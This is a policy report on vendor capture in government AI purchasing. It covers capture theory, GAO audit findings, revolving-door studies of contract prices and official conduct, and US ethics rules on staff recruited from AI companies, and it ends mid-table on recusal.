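# Vendor capture in government AI buying and the safeguards against it

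## What vendor capture is and where it enters a government AI purchase

Governments buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. US agencies use it to assess veterans' benefit claims, match travelers' faces at airports and identify possible military targets in imagery, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For each purchase, officials decide whether to use AI at all, what to buy, whom to buy it from and how to judge the result. Vendor capture occurs when one of those decisions serves a vendor's interest because the vendor influenced how officials made it. A vendor, or supplier, is any company that sells, or hopes to sell, an AI system or service to a public body.

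A usable test for vendor capture is whether the decision would have been the same if the people and documents behind it had no tie to the seller. A tie may be a salary, shares, a hoped-for job, a friendship or a paid study. The test removes the tie but keeps the information. Suppose an engineer on loan from a cloud company tells a ministry that the ministry's own servers cannot run the system it wants. If that is true, an independent engineer would have given the same advice and the ministry would have bought the same capacity, so there is no capture. If the independent engineer would also have mentioned a cheaper option that the cloud company does not sell, the tie changed the decision. Contract records can reveal the average effect of supplier ties over many purchases. For a single purchase, the answer is an estimate because nobody can rerun the purchase without the tie, and the estimate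 is only as good as the record of who drafted what and which alternatives they considered.

Vendor capture is broader than bribery. A bribed official knowingly trades a decision for a private payment, but capture can happen without a payment or a crime, and the official may sincerely believe in the product. Lobbying for laws seeks to influence the rules for a whole market, while vendor capture concerns a purchase in which the government is the customer. Ordinary supplier advice is legitimate and unavoidable. Companies demonstrate products, quote prices and answer questions, and the agency knows who is speaking and can ask a rival the same thing. Problems start when the agency has nobody else to ask, or when it adopts the seller's text as its own.

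### Where the idea comes from

The concept comes from the study of regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Occupational licensing was one of his examples. He also argued that researchers should infer a policy's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gains and who loses.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject inferring capture from the fact that someone benefits. Any regulation moves money around, so someone always gains. The objection is even stronger in procurement, where every contract enriches the company that wins it, so a supplier's profit is no evidence of capture.

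Their own definition is much stricter. Regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly" turned away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, demonstrate that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Neither a motive nor a boast is enough. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer predicted it. Similarly,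 a vendor's email about "shaping" a tender does not prove capture on its own.

Capture also comes in degrees. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Strong capture eliminates the benefit. A government can likewise overpay for a useful system, or buy the second-best one, and still gain from having it. The remedy then is a better process, and cancellation may make things worse.

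The test for vendor capture is looser than this standard. It applies to a single purchase and requires no proof that the supplier meant harm or that the public suffered any. A looser test is right for prevention, because recusal (stepping aside from a matter in which one has a financial or personal interest) has to happen before anyone knows how the purchase will turn out. Someone who accuses an agency after the fact should have to meet the heavier burden of proof that Carpenter and Moss describe.

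Neither standard easily covers officials who have come to think like the industry. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) proposes "cultural capture", influence through shared and unspoken assumptions, to explain why US bank regulators spent most of two decades granting the financial sector's wishes, often with no sign of corruption. Kwak describes three mechanisms, in which regulators lean toward people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. Experiments give each mechanism some support. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, though they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another experiment, people whom researchers had labeled "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores, received better offers in a bargaining game.

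The weak step in Kwak's argument is the one from laboratory findings to actual policy decisions. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than one cause and that data on officials' social lives are hard to find. Carpenter and Moss would count a change of outlook as capture only where firms deliberately produced it and the public lost by it. Kwak replies on practical grounds that rules aimed only at material self-interest leave every other kind of influence untouched. The test given above covers an official whose friend works for the vendor, but not one who has never met anyone there and merely admires the founder.

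### How AI companies influence policy

Evidence on AI companies is recent and mostly concerns regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about US policy on general-purpose AI, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people from US civil society and four from European and British organizations. The researchers did not approach anyone who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

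Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means steering which problems policymakers discuss and which yardsticks they use. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture, where company money and computing power shape research, came up in ten, and information management, where companies withhold facts or release flattering ones, came up in nine. Media capture and cultural capture through status each came up in seven. Only four experts named donations and gifts, and the experts disagreed about whether the revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry, mattered much in AI yet.

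The interview sample was small and not random, and interviewees chose from a list of mechanisms the interviewer showed them. The counts indicate which mechanisms informed outsiders worry about most, but not how often each one changes a decision. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. The interviews gave mixed support for Kwak's mechanisms. Several experts described elected officials drawn to the prestige of technology executives, but none suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry as bank regulators had with banks.

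In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of large AI events for known patterns of corporate influence. They found 27, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles tend to cover more visible kinds of influence, so they would seldom report the quiet drafting of a tender document.

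Still, the top channel on Wei and colleagues' list has a close counterpart in purchasing. Interviewees described companies choosing the metrics that others use to judge whether a system is fair or safe. In a purchase, a buyer who adopts the seller's metric likewise lets the seller define success.

### The stages of a purchase

A public AI purchase passes through roughly eight stages. In practice they overlap, and agencies skip some of them.

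| Stage | What the agency settles | A supplier's way in |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Which problem to solve, and whether AI is the answer | Presents a tool before anyone has described a problem |
| Staffing | Who works on the purchase | Has past, present or future employees in the posts |
| Advice | Which outside experts and studies to trust | Sits on the advisory board or pays for the study |
| Requirement | What a bid must satisfy | Supplies wording that fits its own product |
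| Competition | Who may bid, and how to score bids | Persuades officials that no rival can do the work |
| Contract | Price, data rights, testing and exit | Offers its standard terms |
| Monitoring | Whether the system works | Provides the measurements and the results |
| Renewal | Whether to continue, replace or stop | Holds the data and know-how a successor would need |

GAO's audit shows how several of these stages work in practice. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The sample does not represent all federal buying. GAO was not looking for vendor capture, but it found openings for it.

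The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, acquired maintenance-tracking software for buildings that came with a chatbot. GSA's requirements didn't include a chatbot, but the vendor offered it as an extra. GAO says such vendor-driven buying brings in new capabilities quickly, but warns of unplanned costs and of systems that become less reliable over time when the contract has no terms for AI.

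Officials working on automated support for veterans' claims told GAO that they lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing a supplier. Maven, the Pentagon program that analyzes imagery for possible targets, began without well-defined requirements because the department wanted results fast. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and wrote firmer requirements into later contracts. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), staff facing a deadline bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract, so they could not require the vendor to test it after the award.

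FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but wrote nothing down, and at renewal FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months. Officials reported in February 2026 that the agency had retired the system. Haste and thin staffing explain all of these episodes without any scheming by a supplier. But a supplier that did want to steer a purchase would need such gaps, and an undocumented flaw leaves a later reviewer little to apply the test to.

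Agencies now face another risk of capture at the competition stage, because some evaluators use generative AI to help assess bids. Timm (2026), a lawyer who represents contractors, argues in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* that evaluators do this without adequate controls, and notes that no bid protest on the issue has yet been decided on the merits. If the tool's vendor also has an interest in the contract, its product helps score the vendor's own bid or a rival's.

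### Why AI makes capture harder to police

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture thrives in AI and digital platforms because the technology moves fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise look for people who have it, and those people often work for the dominant companies. The shortage of expertise in government procurement is getting worse. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a critique of the Pentagon's AI strategy, describes how retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the acquisition workforce just as the strategy leaves more to the remaining staff's judgment.

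Secrecy makes the problem worse. A buyer can inspect a truck, but the supplier of a language model decides how much to disclose about its training data and the failures the supplier has seen. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees noted that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its predecessors. Developers also update models continually, so an evaluation may describe a version no longer in use. Officials at the US standards institute NIST told GAO that well-defined universal tests do not exist.

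General-purpose tools weaken the first stage of the purchase in particular. An agency that buys a payroll system knows what it is for, but Goodwin and Salem (2026) observe in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that agencies tend to buy AI for "intelligence" in general. That creates pressure to give it more and more tasks, so demand grows after the purchase. Familiarity also adds to demand. Edwards (2025) describes in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* how the public's embrace of chatbots, fed by company hype, makes their wide use seem normal. There can also be less competition than there appears to be. Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have all built Anthropic's Claude into products that federal agencies use, so bids from different vendors may rely on the same model.

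Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, sees a corruption risk in how agencies buy AI. The article "Buying Blind", the subject of a podcast interview announced by GW TAI (2026), argues that AI enlarges the old risks of public contracting and adds new ones, because agencies are buying quickly, on commercial terms, with limited rights to audit or test what they get. The project began with the hope that AI would reduce procurement risk. Weak audit rights make misconduct easier to hide, but not necessarily more common.

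In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the current American approach "regulation by contract" and judges it inadequate. Where few general rules exist, the contract sets the limits on how officials may use a system, and the supplier negotiates that contract with the government. A company with influence over a purchase can then get what it would once have had to lobby a legislature for.

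### The cost of keeping industry out

Despite the risk of capture, there is a serious case against keeping suppliers at a distance. Nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry, according to Stanford figures that GAO cites, so sellers and their former employees hold much of the knowledge a buyer needs. Wei and colleagues worry about capture but still call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. They warn that limits on moving between government and industry must leave room for governments to hire top technical experts.

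Government buyers can also make mistakes because they know too little about AI. Army officials told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing infrastructure it needs for years afterward. Someone who had run such systems commercially would be less likely to make that mistake. Caution also slows purchases. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a conventional contract can take two years to award, by which point the agency is no longer buying anything innovative. And if every conversation with a vendor looks like capture, careful officials will stop talking to vendors and write requirements that no good product meets.

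Knowledgeable buyers sometimes turn vendors down. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have totaled more than $500 million annually. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for detecting suicide risk after concluding that it improved too little on existing ones to justify the extra cost. After their poor start, Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts and tested the products before committing to larger purchases. That approach uses companies' knowledge but lets the government judge the products itself, provided it has people who can interpret the test results. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said that such people were hard to get.

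## What supplier ties do to public contracts, as measured

Economists have tried to measure whether ties between officials and companies help or harm the public, mostly by linking contract records or official decisions to people's careers. Their studies draw on two rival explanations.

The capture explanation is that officials favor a company because they used to work there, hope to work there or know someone who does. The skill explanation is that the people who move between government and industry are good at their jobs. A former contracting officer knows what a strong bid looks like, and an official who wants a private career has reason to do public work well because future employers may notice.

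| Outcome | Capture predicts | Skill predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins | The connected company, mostly where officials have discretion | The company with the better or cheaper bid |
| Price | Higher for the same product | The same or lower |
| Quality | Worse, because weak offers get through | The same or better |
| Conduct of officials who want a private job | Lenient toward possible employers | Strict, to show competence |

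A connected company's higher win rate can reflect either capture or skill. Suppose two companies each bid for 100 similar contracts. One employs a former official and wins 30, while the other employs none and wins 20. Old colleagues could have steered the ten extra contracts to the connected company, or the former official could have written better bids. Prices and results help distinguish the two explanations. If the connected company charged $110 for something its rival sold at $100, and delivered nothing better, capture is more likely. If it charged $90 for equal quality, skill is more likely.

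### Board connections and elections

Researchers can use elections to measure the effect of political ties, because an election changes the value of a company's ties without changing the company. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examined the 1994 US midterms, when control of both houses of Congress changed parties. Listed companies whose directors had ties to the winning party then gained federal contracts, while companies tied to the losing party lost them. The paper calls the change "significant and large", and it remained after the researchers accounted for industry and other company characteristics. An earlier version (Rocholl, Goldman and So, 2007) classified S&P 500 companies by their directors' past political posts and found the same pattern after the presidency changed parties in the 2000 election.

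An election does not improve a company's products, so general competence cannot explain the result. A narrower skill still could, because a director who understands the incoming party's priorities becomes more useful when that party takes over. The value of contracts won also does not show whether the government overpaid.

Naked Capitalism's *Politicians on Corporate Boards and the Cost of Public Procurement* (2024) describes research on how political ties affect contract prices. The research compared what a public buyer paid the same company when it had ties to the party in power and when it did not. Eleven elections produced about 370 changes in companies' connections. Connected companies' contracts were overpriced, even when the researchers looked only at close elections, whose winners were hard to predict.

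Evidence from Ecuador also tends to support capture. *Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts* (Brugues, Brugues and Giambra) finds that a new tie to the public sector raised a company's chance of winning a contract by 2.8 percentage points, from about 20 percent. The gain was largest where officials had most discretion, and there was none in contracts that the government allocated by lottery. The lottery result makes it unlikely that newly connected companies were simply growing or bidding more often. It can't show whether they won through favoritism or better bids, since a lottery ignores both. Better evidence on that question comes from an earlier version of the paper, which reports that connected companies charged more for the same goods and were less efficient producers. It estimates the overpricing at roughly $475 million a year.

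Another approach is to compare one company's dealings with different buyers, since general skill should help it with all of them but a friendship helps only where the friend works. *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* documents companies in South Korea gaining contracts from the public buyers they had ties to. This comparison rules out general skill as the explanation, but detailed knowledge of one buyer's needs could produce the same pattern.

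Defense studies find large differences, but the cause is less certain. *Political Connections and Government Contracting* finds that, across several countries, companies with managers who had served in the buying country's military received defense contracts worth around 40 percent more. *The Lions Share* finds that when the US government had more money to spend, companies that lobbied received about a third more in defense contracts than companies that did not. Its data cannot establish that lobbying was the cause, but the gains went mainly to companies with limited ability to support the Pentagon efficiently, and arose mainly when contracts received less scrutiny. That pattern would be unexpected if the companies had won more because they were more skilled.

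### Share prices when executives join the Pentagon

Most of those studies concern links to parties or politicians. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) instead covers people who moved between companies and the US Defense Department. Luechinger and Moser began with all 383 people who held Senate-confirmed posts there across six administrations, and traced each person's employers in the two years before and after government service. They found 85 links between new appointees and listed companies, and 85 between departing appointees and the companies that hired them.

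For each announcement, Luechinger and Moser calculated the company's abnormal return, the change in its share price beyond what the market's movement that day would predict. When someone from a company received a Pentagon post, the abnormal return averaged 0.82 percent in one day, or about $400 million for a company worth $50 billion. When a company hired a former appointee, the abnormal return was 0.79 percent, though the statistical evidence is weaker. The effect of Pentagon appointments was larger for former board members, top posts and more surprising announcements. Placebo events, chosen to check the method, showed no effect.

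Investors evidently expected these appointments to raise the companies' profits. The result held after Luechinger and Moser adjusted for industry-wide share movements, so a general expectation of higher defense spending does not explain it. But share prices reflect what investors believe about future profits, not whether the profits arrived or whether they came from favors, inside knowledge of what the Pentagon needed, or better products. Luechinger and Moser also cite earlier research that found no significant share-price reaction at companies with ties to Vice President Dick Cheney when there was important news about him, including news about his health.

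Individual cases are also hard to interpret. James Roche, a former Northrop Grumman executive, was Secretary of the Air Force and the deciding official in the competition for the F-35 fighter. Northrop was a main partner on the winning team. An official with no ties to Northrop might have chosen the same aircraft, and the share-price data cannot show whether one would have.

### Medicine purchasing in Brazil

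Purchase prices measure the effect of supplier ties more directly than share prices do. Barbosa and Straub (2015), in *The Value of Revolving Doors in Public Procurement*, combined about 2.3 million Brazilian public contracts for drugs, medical supplies and hospital equipment with employment records for the country's formal workforce. Between 2000 and 2009, the period the contracts cover, 3,639 people moved from a public body to one of its suppliers, and 5,164 moved the other way.

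Barbosa and Straub compared the prices that the same public body paid the same supplier for the same product in periods with and without a shared worker. They controlled for changes that affected all of a supplier's sales or all of a public body's purchases in a given period. The results differed sharply by direction.

While an official still worked for a public body, that body paid about 18 percent less to the supplier that would later hire the official. After the official moved, prices were still about 10 percent lower, and the supplier sold more to the official's old employer. Most rules on the revolving door assume the opposite. Barbosa and Straub attribute the lower prices to officials who want a job in industry and bargain hard to show how capable they are.

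Corruption could also explain the low prices. An official might leak rivals' bids to a favored company, which could then undercut them and reward the official with a job. In Brazil, automated online auctions, in which officials are unlikely to see the bids, grew from 2 percent of contract value in 2005 to 42 percent a year later. If leaks had caused the low prices, the effect should have shrunk as these auctions spread, but it stayed the same.

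When people moved from a supplier to a public body, the public body bought about 16 percent more from that supplier each year, though prices did not clearly change. The extra sales disappeared once online auctions spread. Barbosa and Straub consider this consistent with collusion that the auctions made harder.

The collusion explanation is plausible but less well supported than the finding on prices. Most of the extra buying occurred while the worker was still at the supplier. The worker may have obtained inside information and later received a public job as a reward, but an agency might also hire a sales representative whose help it had come to rely on. The auctions may have attracted new competitors as well as stopping leaks.

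Barbosa and Straub estimate that total spending would have been 3.5 percent higher if no one had moved from public bodies to suppliers, and 1.3 percent lower if no one had moved from suppliers to public bodies. The second figure does not measure waste, because a hospital may have needed the extra supplies. The records do not measure quality, so a low price could reflect an inferior product, although this is less likely with standardized goods. The study also counted everyone who changed employers, including people with no say over purchases.

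The type of official may matter too. The savings came from career civil servants, while prices rose after political appointees joined suppliers. Only 152 appointees made that move, and Barbosa and Straub call this part of the analysis illustrative.

### Officials who judge possible employers

Patent examiners behaved quite differently from the Brazilian civil servants. Many leave the US Patent and Trademark Office for law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched examiners' decisions on about 1.02 million applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners' later employers. The office assigns applications within each technical specialty more or less at random, so examiners could not simply pick easy applications from the firms they liked.

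Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. They were also more lenient toward other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, which suggests they wanted to have several possible employers. They were most lenient in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common proxy for quality. This makes the case for capture much stronger. If examiners approved more of a firm's applications and wanted to join it because its work was good, the lower quality of the patents would be hard to explain.

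Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that the government should restrict where examiners work next. A cooling-off period, during which a former official may not take certain jobs, could discourage talented people from joining the office. The hope of a private job may also make examiners work harder overall, even if it biases some decisions. The setting also differs from procurement, because a single examiner has great discretion and the supervisor's approval is mostly a "rubber stamp".

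Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, showed the opposite tendency. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later joined private law firms. The researchers judged a lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

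Lawyers who left government for firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while there. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of specialization was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Talent might explain part of this, since better lawyers win more and receive more job offers, but the result held when deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving.

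Enforcement was weaker on some measures, however, when lawyers who later left for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. Connections should be worth most in these cases. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results for lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, though that sample was smaller.

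The study covers only cases in which the SEC had filed charges. An official who wanted to please a future employer could do so earlier, by never opening a case. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. The equivalent mistake in procurement would be to examine how officials scored bids but not who wrote the requirement.

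All three groups of officials had private careers in mind, so job prospects alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. deHaan and colleagues stress the employer's reason for hiring. Government lawyers gain by building and displaying expertise if that is what law firms want, but by being accommodating if the firms want influence. How easily others can observe good work probably matters too. A low price for a standard drug or a large damages award is visible at once, while a weak patent may go unnoticed for years. The role of visibility is an inference from three very different settings, but it would explain why ambition helped the public in two of them and hurt it in the third.

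### How many officials move, and what companies gain

Any rule on officials leaving government to work for contractors affects many people. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) matched Pentagon personnel files with tax records for 14 of the largest defense contractors. In 2019 these companies employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials who had left the department since 2014. About 94 percent had been acquisition officials, such as program managers and contracting officers, rather than generals or senior executives. The 1,718 were under 2 percent of the 100,660 senior or acquisition officials who left in those years, though others may have joined companies outside the sample.

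The companies did not have a reliable count of these employees. Ten of them reported 816, while GAO's matching found 1,149 at the same ten. No rule requires contractors to keep this information, and several said their personnel systems could not easily produce it. An agency that relies on a supplier to disclose which former officials it employs may therefore get an incomplete answer even if the supplier is honest.

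GAO counted the former officials each company employed but did not measure their effect on contracts. Its figures show no simple link between the number of former officials at a company and the value of its contracts. Raytheon employed 315 and had $7.5 billion in Pentagon contract obligations in fiscal 2019, while Lockheed Martin employed 253 and had $13.4 billion. Atlantic Diving Supply employed ten or fewer and had $3.1 billion. Weapons developers hired far more of these officials than companies selling commercial products, so hiring may depend more on the type of product than on the size of the business.

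An earlier GAO audit came closer to showing potential conflicts. GAO estimated that at least 422 of 2,435 former officials working for 52 contractors in 2006 could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies. At least nine could have worked on the same contracts they had handled in government. The two audits covered different sets of companies, so their totals do not show a trend.

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) covers industries beyond defense. It reports that 495 of 6,430 directors and executive officers at S&P 500 companies, or 7.7 percent, had worked in government before taking their current jobs. Of the 500 companies, 298 had at least one such director or officer.

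*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* covers former officials of 187 agencies and finds that companies became more likely to win public contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left government within the previous two years. The researchers attribute this to knowledge rather than favors. In a ProMarket summary of the work, *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), they report no systematic evidence of officials trading decisions for jobs, even among presidential appointees. They concede that such trades may be too rare to detect in a broad sample, since few regulators have enough power to make one worthwhile.

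Yet after companies appointed former regulators, their simpler contracts were more likely to be renegotiated at a higher cost to the government. Simple purchases should need few changes, unlike complex projects. One possible reason for the increases is that the new hires knew how to get more money out of an existing contract.

This complicates the debate over capture versus skill, because a supplier uses the skill it hires for its own benefit. Government officials may be honest and still get a worse deal. Recusal would not help, since nobody in government has a conflict of interest. The agency would need contract managers who know as much as the company's new hire.

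### What carries over to AI purchases

None of these studies isolates AI purchases, and much of the data is old. The SEC cases end in 2007, the Brazilian contracts in 2009 and the patent applications in 2015. GAO's 14 contractors include weapons makers, drug distributors and a delivery company, but no AI specialist.

The closest evidence is Eliet-Doillet's study of venture capital firms that hired former US officials. It uses the 2019 government shutdown as an outside event that increased the number of officials looking for work. Startups with a former official as lead investor or investor-appointed director received nearly $1 million more in federal awards and were 8 percentage points more likely to raise further financing. Eliet-Doillet concludes that the officials' expertise explains these results better than favors do. The extra awards fit either explanation. The later financing is somewhat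 better evidence of expertise because investors were risking their own money, although they may simply have valued the government revenue.

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI buying. An 18 percent saving on standard medicines does not help estimate the price of targeting software, which has no catalog price and few close substitutes. Online auctions, the safeguard that worked in Brazil, also suit AI poorly because they select the lowest bid and treat the products as interchangeable.

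The conditions behind these effects transfer to AI buying better than the effects themselves. In Ecuador, ties mattered most where officials had discretion. At the patent office, leniency toward applicants was associated with lower quality that took years to show. AI purchases often combine discretion with slow-to-appear quality problems, as suggested by the weak selection criteria and the unrecorded flaw that GAO found in its audit of AI acquisitions. The worrying patent office findings are therefore probably more relevant to AI than the reassuring ones from Brazilian hospitals.

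In Brazil and at the SEC, officials who later left for private employers had on average served the public at least as well as those who stayed, so the evidence does not support treating every move to industry as a betrayal. The evidence on people who move from industry into government is more mixed. Companies' share prices rose when their executives joined the Pentagon, and Brazilian agencies bought more from their new employees' former companies, but SEC lawyers from private practice performed about the same as others. These findings favor keeping newcomers away from their former employers' contracts over refusing to hire them.

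The studies mostly cover people who leave one employer before joining another, or directors with political connections. They do not cover AI suppliers' ties to people who advise a government while still holding a company job or unvested shares, as can happen in arrangements such as the US Army's Detachment 201.

An agency cannot easily fill these gaps from its own records. Barbosa and Straub needed millions of purchases of comparable goods to measure price differences reliably. An agency with a dozen AI contracts, each for a different system, could not tell a price difference of that size from ordinary variation.

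## Hiring and borrowing staff from AI companies

An agency can control its ties to suppliers even if it cannot measure how they affect its contracts, and it can start with the people it recruits. US agencies now recruit from AI companies on three kinds of terms. Recruits may leave the company for good and sell or give up their shares in it, take leave for a year or two and then go back, or work for the government part-time while keeping their company job.

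Terms that are easier for recruits leave them with stronger ties to their company. Few executives would resign and surrender their stock for a government salary, but several have agreed to give the Army about two weeks a year. An engineer on leave may still gain when the company wins a contract and will soon be working there again, while one who has resigned and sold their stock gains nothing directly.

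Two federal criminal laws govern these ties. One, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" if they know that it will directly and predictably affect their financial interests. An ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025) lists other interests that count as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, a prospective employer and any organization where the official is an employee, even an unpaid one. An engineer on leave from Microsoft therefore has to treat Microsoft's interests as personal ones, even without owning shares.

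Officials can comply with section 208 by recusing themselves or getting rid of the asset. They can also seek an ethics waiver, which is written permission to work on a matter despite a financial interest in it. An agency may grant one if it judges the interest too insubstantial to affect the integrity of the official's work. Regulations separately exempt some small holdings.

Section 209 bars anyone but the government from paying federal employees for their government work, and both the payer and the recipient risk a fine or prison. A company can break this law even if the employee never works on a matter that affects the company.

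### The Justice Department's opinion on Tech Force

Section 209 became an obstacle when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025. The program recruits mostly early-career technologists for one or two years to speed up the government's adoption of AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, roughly thirty companies had agreed to support it by early 2026, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. OPM later added more, including Scale AI and Cognition AI. Partner companies can offer training, nominate their own employees for temporary service and help alumni find private jobs. The Pentagon has its own recruiting effort under the program, called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

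Technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promised shares that the company hands over in installments, or "vests", during their employment. Employees who resign usually lose their unvested shares. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wanted recruits to take unpaid leave from their companies and keep vesting. It asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether the continued vesting would count as outside pay for government work.

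The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), dated March 3, concluded that it generally would not. The office considered a hypothetical Company A, a large, publicly traded technology business with many kinds of customers, including the agency that the recruit joins. In December 2024, Company A awards an employee stock that vests quarterly over three years, provided only that the employee stays with the company. In January 2026, the employee starts a 12-month government job on unpaid leave.

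A payment violates section 209 if it has an "intentional, direct link" to the government service. The office uses six factors to look for such a link.

| Factor | How it applied to Tech Force |
|---|---|
| Dealings between the company and the agency | A contract is unlikely to matter if it is a small part of both sides' business |
| The recruit's power to influence the agency for the company | Low, for project staff who recuse themselves |
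| The company's stated intent | Companies will declare that they are not paying for government work |
| Signs of another motive | The stock rewards past work and gives employees a reason to stay |
| Whether people outside government get the same | Employees on medical or parental leave keep vesting too |
| The basis for the payment | The company fixed the amounts and dates before the government job came up |

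Suppose the award was worth $400,000 and vests in 12 installments of about $33,333. Four installments, totaling about $133,333, arrive in 2025 while the employee still works at Company A. Four more arrive during the year in government, and the last four arrive after the employee returns. The office reasons that the installments paid during the government year do not reward government service, because they would have arrived on the same dates if the employee had stayed at work or gone on parental leave.

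That is a persuasive interpretation of section 209, but the recruit still gains if Company A does well. On the first day in government, the recruit is still due to receive $266,667 of stock, and a 10 percent rise in the share price would add about $26,667 to that. Section 208 has to address this incentive, and the office did not examine whether section 208 could. OPM told the office to assume that recruits would be recused from any matter affecting their company.

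The conclusion about pay relies heavily on the assumption that recusal works in practice. Recusal is the office's main reason for thinking that a recruit could not influence the agency on the company's behalf, and it also makes the company's contracts with the agency less troubling.

The office also limited its approval to standard stock awards. It did not consider executives' pay packages or stock from start-ups. A new award during government service could break the law. So could giving employees on government leave benefits that colleagues on comparable leave do not get, such as longer health insurance. The office advised companies to make any discretionary awards before they decide whom to nominate, so that the awards do not raise suspicion.

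OPM described the recruits as project staff at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale, with no policymaking role, and said the target recruit was young and relatively inexperienced. Yet an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*) that the opinion would probably matter mostly for the 100 or more managers coming from partner companies. A manager can hold a GS-14 post, but is more likely than a junior engineer to have an individually negotiated pay package and a say in what a team buys.

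Some partner companies are a poor match for the hypothetical Company A too. Anduril, for example, makes weapons and was privately held when its former employee Obadal joined the Army in 2025. The office said a contract could be a problem if it made up a large part of the company's revenue or of a small agency's budget. It suggested that a company with unusually strong ties to an agency might avoid sending people there, but did not think the law required this. Agencies could adopt the suggestion as a rule without losing much, since most recruits could do similar work in another department.

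In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), OPM director Scott Kupor calls the opinion binding on the executive branch and promises more exchange programs. The office that issued the opinion had noted that its reasoning could also cover other industries. But it approved the arrangement only on its face, so each company's leave policy and each recruit's stock still need checking.

### Which work recusal covers

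Recusal depends on the meaning of "particular matter". Under federal ethics regulations, the term covers decisions focused on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable class of them, but not broad policies that affect a large and varied group. For a recruit on leave from a company that sells AI models, the rule applies roughly as follows.

| Task | Must the recruit step aside? | Why |
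|---|---|---|
| Scoring the employer's bid, or a rival's bid in the same competition | Yes | The award directly affects the employer's revenue |
| Judging whether the employer's system works well enough to renew | Yes | The judgment affects an existing contract |
| Writing a requirement that the employer could meet | Usually | It depends on how predictable the effect on the employer is |
| Setting terms for all suppliers of AI models | Probably | The suppliers are a small, identifiable class |
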